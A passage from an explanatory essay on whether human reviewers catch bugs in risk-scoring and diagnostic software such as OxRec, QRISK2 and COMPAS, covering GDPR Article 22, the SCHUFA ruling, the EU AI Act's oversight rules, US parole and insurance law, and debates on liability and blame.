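Repairs have often taken much longer than they should. The consultants' findings on PATTERN came out in January 2021. The prison system then corrected the typing mistakes in the scoring form, but the Department of Justice postponed new weights until it had discussed the method with a review committee and the attorney general had approved it. The corrected version came into use in April 2022, 15 months after the findings. Dutch officers kept using OxRec for about seven months after the inspectors' warning, and Washington's bug went unfixed for three years after staff confirmed it.

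Cheaper ways to find faults won't change this by themselves, and AI code audits may find more faults than agencies have staff to deal with. Agencies can prepare by deciding who may switch the software off and how staff will work without it, which the Dutch probation organisations had to work out before they paused OxRec.

### When these checks can replace a reviewer

The fifth premise is probably false for a published formula with about a dozen inputs. Automated tests, running a second program on every case, and a modest yearly audit would catch most wrong weights, swapped formulas and missing codes, which reviewers rarely notice. These checks would also cost much less than having someone consider every score. An agency that uses such a formula could stop using case reviews to find bugs, though it might still want a person to show mercy or hear the prisoner's side.

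The premise is stronger for software that reads images. Nobody can specify the correct output for a new mammogram in advance, and two AI systems may miss the same cancer, so a radiologist's independent reading is one of the few standards available for comparison. Reviewers are also more useful in the first months after an update, before an audit has had time to find bugs, and wherever a mistake causes irreversible harm.

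In those settings the other checks work best alongside reviewers, partly because analysts can use the first estimates that reviewers record. If the clinic can have doctors independently read only some of its cases, it should choose those cases at random so that the readings also serve as an audit sample.

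## What the law counts as human review

An agency that uses a simple published formula may be able to find most bugs more cheaply through tests and audits than through human review, but the law may still require it to involve a person in each decision. Some rules require only that someone formally approve the result, while others require a reviewer with the information and authority to change it. Few require evidence that reviewers notice faulty outputs.

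### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. There must then be safeguards, which generally include the person's right to have a human intervene, give their side and contest the result. Decisions that use health data need either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

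An organisation might try to avoid these duties by having an employee click "approve" on every result. EU data protection regulators addressed this in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). Review must be more than a "token gesture", according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's summary of the first version, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Arkansas's nurses would not have met this standard, because they filled in the questionnaire but couldn't change the hours of care.

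The EU's highest court, the CJEU, went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German company, estimates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked for details, SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of the method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

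The court held that SCHUFA's calculation was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

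The case concerned credit, but a hospital that relies heavily on a score from an outside supplier could face the same argument. (Police and prisons mostly come under a separate EU directive, which has a similar rule.) A court would then have to consider what reviewers do with a score as well as what they are allowed to do. Catalan prison officials, who disagree with their risk tool 3.2% of the time, might find it hard to show that they don't draw strongly on it. But high agreement is ambiguous, because someone who carefully checks a very accurate score will also usually agree with it. Judgements that reviewers recorded before seeing the score, or tests of whether they catch planted errors, would be much better evidence.

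The court also said that a national law authorising automated decisions must give people a right to human intervention and also require sound statistical methods and measures to minimise errors. So a government can't meet the GDPR's standard with human review alone.

The European Commission has proposed revising Article 22. According to the campaign group EDRi (2026), the revision would stop treating the decisions it covers as prohibited with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early draft from the member states had dropped this change. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations over the final law were still to come, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so the existing article continues to apply.

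### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals more directly with faults. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, which include tools that assess someone's risk of reoffending and many medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", which is the closest any of these rules comes to the hidden-bug argument.

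But Article 14 requires only that reviewers have the means to catch faults. A developer might comply by supplying good displays and a clear manual, even if the officers using the system miss nearly every error. Under the article, reviewers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts too much of this duty on developers and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. The probation service, for example, decides how many cases an officer handles in a day and whether her manager questions her when she disagrees with the score.

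Besides human review, the Act requires risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and robustness, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after those measures. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act doesn't require this for a reoffending score or a diagnosis.

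None of the high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026, mainly because the technical standards that developers need weren't ready. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* sets out which deadlines apply to law enforcement and medical devices.

| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
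| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Other high-risk systems already on the market at the start date | Only after a significant change in design |

The last row leaves a large gap for hidden bugs. A private clinic could keep using an old diagnostic program indefinitely without these duties, provided nobody significantly changed its design. The bugs in OxRec and QRISK2 lasted for years while the programs were in use, and the Act would do least about private systems already in use.

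### The dispute over OxRec

The Dutch justice inspectorate thinks the AI Act covers OxRec. The Act bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely by profiling them, and *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* says that OxRec appears at first sight to fit this description. The inspectorate classes it as high-risk rather than banned because a probation officer considers other information and makes the final assessment. The tool's lawfulness therefore depends on the officer's judgement, yet the inspectorate doubts that her review is meaningful. It cites advice from the Dutch data protection authority that a reviewer must understand how the automated process works and be able to judge whether its result is justified in the particular case. The officers using OxRec had too little training for that and couldn't see the tool's weights.

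The probation organisations replied that OxRec isn't AI because it doesn't keep learning while in use. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), reject that argument. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for adaptation after deployment but doesn't require it, and most machine-learning systems don't adapt once deployed.

The Act does require a system to "infer" how to produce its predictions, and it is harder to say whether OxRec can. The inspectorate says it can, because OxRec's developers worked out how each factor relates to reoffending from records of Swedish prisoners with known outcomes. But they used Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s. People chose the factors and the structure of the formula, and the computer estimated only the weights. A neural network, by contrast, can pick out young people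 with many convictions as a distinct group without anyone specifying that combination.

Bijlsma and colleagues don't think this distinction settles the matter, since some spam filters that people routinely call machine learning also estimate only weights. The Commission's guidelines take a broad view of inference, but they aren't binding, and Bijlsma and colleagues think a narrower view is defensible too. The Act might cover ordinary statistics in schools, banks and medicine under the broad view, but might not cover scores that affect a person's freedom under the narrow one. They conclude that the EU Court of Justice will have to decide.

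They also question why the inspectorate excluded STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, the tools for sex offences. The inspectorate said that people had devised the scoring rules, but those rules also came from statistical research. And a tool that an officer fills in on paper can't be an AI system under the Act, because the definition requires a machine.

This dispute matters less to someone worried about hidden bugs. Washington State's release-date program applied rules that people had written and learned nothing from data, so it would probably fall outside the Act under either view. Yet a fault in the program led the state to release as many as 3,200 people early. A law meant to catch such faults would have to apply based on what the software decides rather than how its developers built it.

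### Sentencing and parole in the United States

The Wisconsin Supreme Court issued the best-known American ruling on risk scores, *State v. Loomis*, in 2016. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, and Loomis argued that he couldn't properly challenge his COMPAS risk score because the formula was secret. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS as long as it didn't determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. Judges also had to explain what else supported the sentence. Reports containing a score had to carry written warnings, including that the formula was secret and that scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals.

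The court thought Loomis had enough opportunity to challenge the score because he could check the answers and public records that went into it. That would help someone like Glenn Rodríguez, whose form had a wrong answer. But a defendant scored by OxRec could confirm that all 13 answers were right and still get a wrong percentage. The warnings don't help much either, because they cover the model's limits but not the possibility that the installed copy may be faulty.

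A Virginia law in force since July 2025 requires a human decision-maker for parole, bail and sentencing decisions that draw on an AI tool's recommendation. People can challenge the recommendation wherever the law already lets them object. Louisiana's rule, which lets a score alone keep a prisoner from a hearing, would be hard to reconcile with the Virginia law. But the Virginia law doesn't specify how closely the decision-maker must look at the case, so a quick approval might satisfy it.

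New York's rules constrain the reviewer instead. If the parole board refuses someone despite a favourable COMPAS score, it must identify the part of the assessment it is departing from and give a reason specific to that person. The New York State Board of Parole's *Administrative Appeal Decision* (2021) concerns a man serving 25 years to life for murder, whom the board had refused parole in November 2020. He appealed within the parole system, on the listed ground that the board had not considered COMPAS or had departed from it. Three commissioners vacated the refusal in September 2021. The published record gives no reasons, so it is weak evidence of how strictly the board enforces the rule. Such a reversal normally leads to a new hearing rather than release.

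This duty to explain could prevent some careless refusals, but it applies only when a board departs from the score. A board that accepts a high score and refuses parole doesn't have to justify its trust in the score. If a bug makes scores too high, the rule gives the board no extra reason to question them.

### Diagnostic software and health insurers

American medical law sometimes treats the doctor's review as a substitute for the regulator's. Under a 2016 statute, some software that advises doctors isn't a medical device, so it doesn't need FDA clearance. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and the doctor must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to be more lenient toward software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate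 and the software meets the other conditions.

The exemption makes sense if the likely problem is bad advice. A doctor who can see that a program recommends a drug because of a patient's kidney function can decide whether she agrees. It makes less sense for hidden bugs, because the explanation on the screen may describe what the program should do rather than what it does. An English GP might have noticed a diagnosis missing from the QRISK2 form, but not a wrong weight in the calculation. Hospitals may therefore need to test exempt software more than software the FDA has reviewed.

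California regulates insurers that use algorithms to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. Since January 2025, state law has allowed only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse, delay or reduce care on grounds of medical necessity. The decision must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Insurers can still approve care automatically, so the law requires human review only for decisions that would hurt the patient if they were wrong. Insurers must also periodically review how well the software performs.

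How much good a human reviewer does depends on how long she spends on each case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. If the figure is right, doctors formally made every decision but could hardly have read the files.

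### Ben Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green thinks problems like these are typical of rules that require human oversight. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Twenty of them, including the GDPR, restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. The others emphasise an official's discretion to depart from the algorithm, or call for "meaningful" human involvement.

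His first objection is that most of the evidence suggests people can't reliably do what these policies require of them. The objection is convincing for small, consistent errors but less convincing for gross ones, as Allegheny County's call workers showed.

Green's second objection is that if reviewers can't catch the errors, requiring human review makes a poor algorithm look safe. Officials can then adopt a tool they might otherwise have had to reject. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the result. OxRec fits fairly well. The officer's involvement kept it out of the banned category, and officials could point to her judgement when people asked about the tool, although nobody had shown that officers could tell when it was wrong.

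Green would allow governments to use algorithms, but not to let them decide alone. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. If the algorithm violates basic rights or isn't trustworthy, the agency shouldn't use it even with a human reviewer. The agency would then publish its justification, and it couldn't use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it.

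This would force agencies to test an assumption that most of them now make without evidence. But it would have exposed the bugs in OxRec only if the rules also required a test of the installed copy. The proposal would also need enforcement. The GDPR already required the probation organisations to write a data protection impact assessment, which analyses a system's risks to people, for each of their four risk tools, but the inspectors found that they hadn't done any.

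The law professor Talia Gillis argues in ECGI's *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”* (2022) that regulators should test the official and the algorithm together. Canada requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases, but its rules on testing for bias cover only the algorithm's results. Such tests can mislead. Gillis and two colleagues used a mathematical model to show that if a biased official makes the final decision, removing a characteristic such as race from the algorithm's inputs can widen the gap between groups.

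Defenders of review can reply that these rules aren't only about accuracy. Article 22 lets people give their side and contest a decision, and a parole hearing gives a prisoner a chance to persuade someone. Officials who are bad at spotting wrong scores may still listen well to the people affected. Green largely accepts this, since he agrees that ethical judgements about an individual's circumstances need a person to make them. A legislature could keep the hearing for that reason and require separate checks for bugs, instead of assuming that the hearing will find them.

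The reply is weaker on responsibility, because the official who takes the blame may have had no real chance to prevent the fault.

### Blame for a faulty score

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame when it fails, protecting the technology's reputation, even though the operator had little control over the system. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both stressed the operators' mistakes, although the design of the systems had made those mistakes much more likely.

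Suppose the woman whose arthritis the QRISK2 calculator missed has a heart attack. Her score was 8% when it should have been 11%, so her doctor followed the guidance and did not offer her a statin. She remembers the doctor telling her that her risk was low, but she has never met the people who built the code table.

To win a negligence claim, she would generally have to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonable professional. Following a nationally recommended score is a good defence, but her lawyer could point out that the doctor knew about the arthritis and that the calculator's arthritis field was blank. After a heart attack the blank field looks like an obvious warning, although during the ten-minute appointment it was one of many on the screen. The doctor would also have taken a legal risk by departing from the score, as Froomkin and colleagues warn.

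The woman would also have to show that the mistake caused her heart attack, which may be harder. Suppose a statin would have cut her risk by a quarter. Of 100 women like her, 11 would have a heart attack or stroke without the drug and about eight with it, so there is about a one-in-four chance that the drug would have prevented hers. English courts normally require a chance above 50%, although some American states allow claims for a lost chance. If the software made the same mistake for 10,000 such women who would all have taken the drug, it would cause about 275 heart attacks and strokes, but none of the women could prove that hers was one of them.

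The threat of lawsuits gives software companies little reason to look for small, consistent bugs, even when the total harm is large. A new EU directive on defective products may help a little. For software put on the market after 9 December 2026, it lets people claim compensation from the maker without proving negligence. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, which might include the faulty code, and in technically complex cases they can sometimes presume that a defect caused the harm.

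Fear of blame can also make review less effective. If a doctor can get into trouble for departing from a score but not for following it, she will tend to follow it, even when she suspects a fault. A hospital could protect staff who report a suspicious output in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong. It could also record what was on the doctor's screen when she decided, so that a later investigation judges her by what she could have known.
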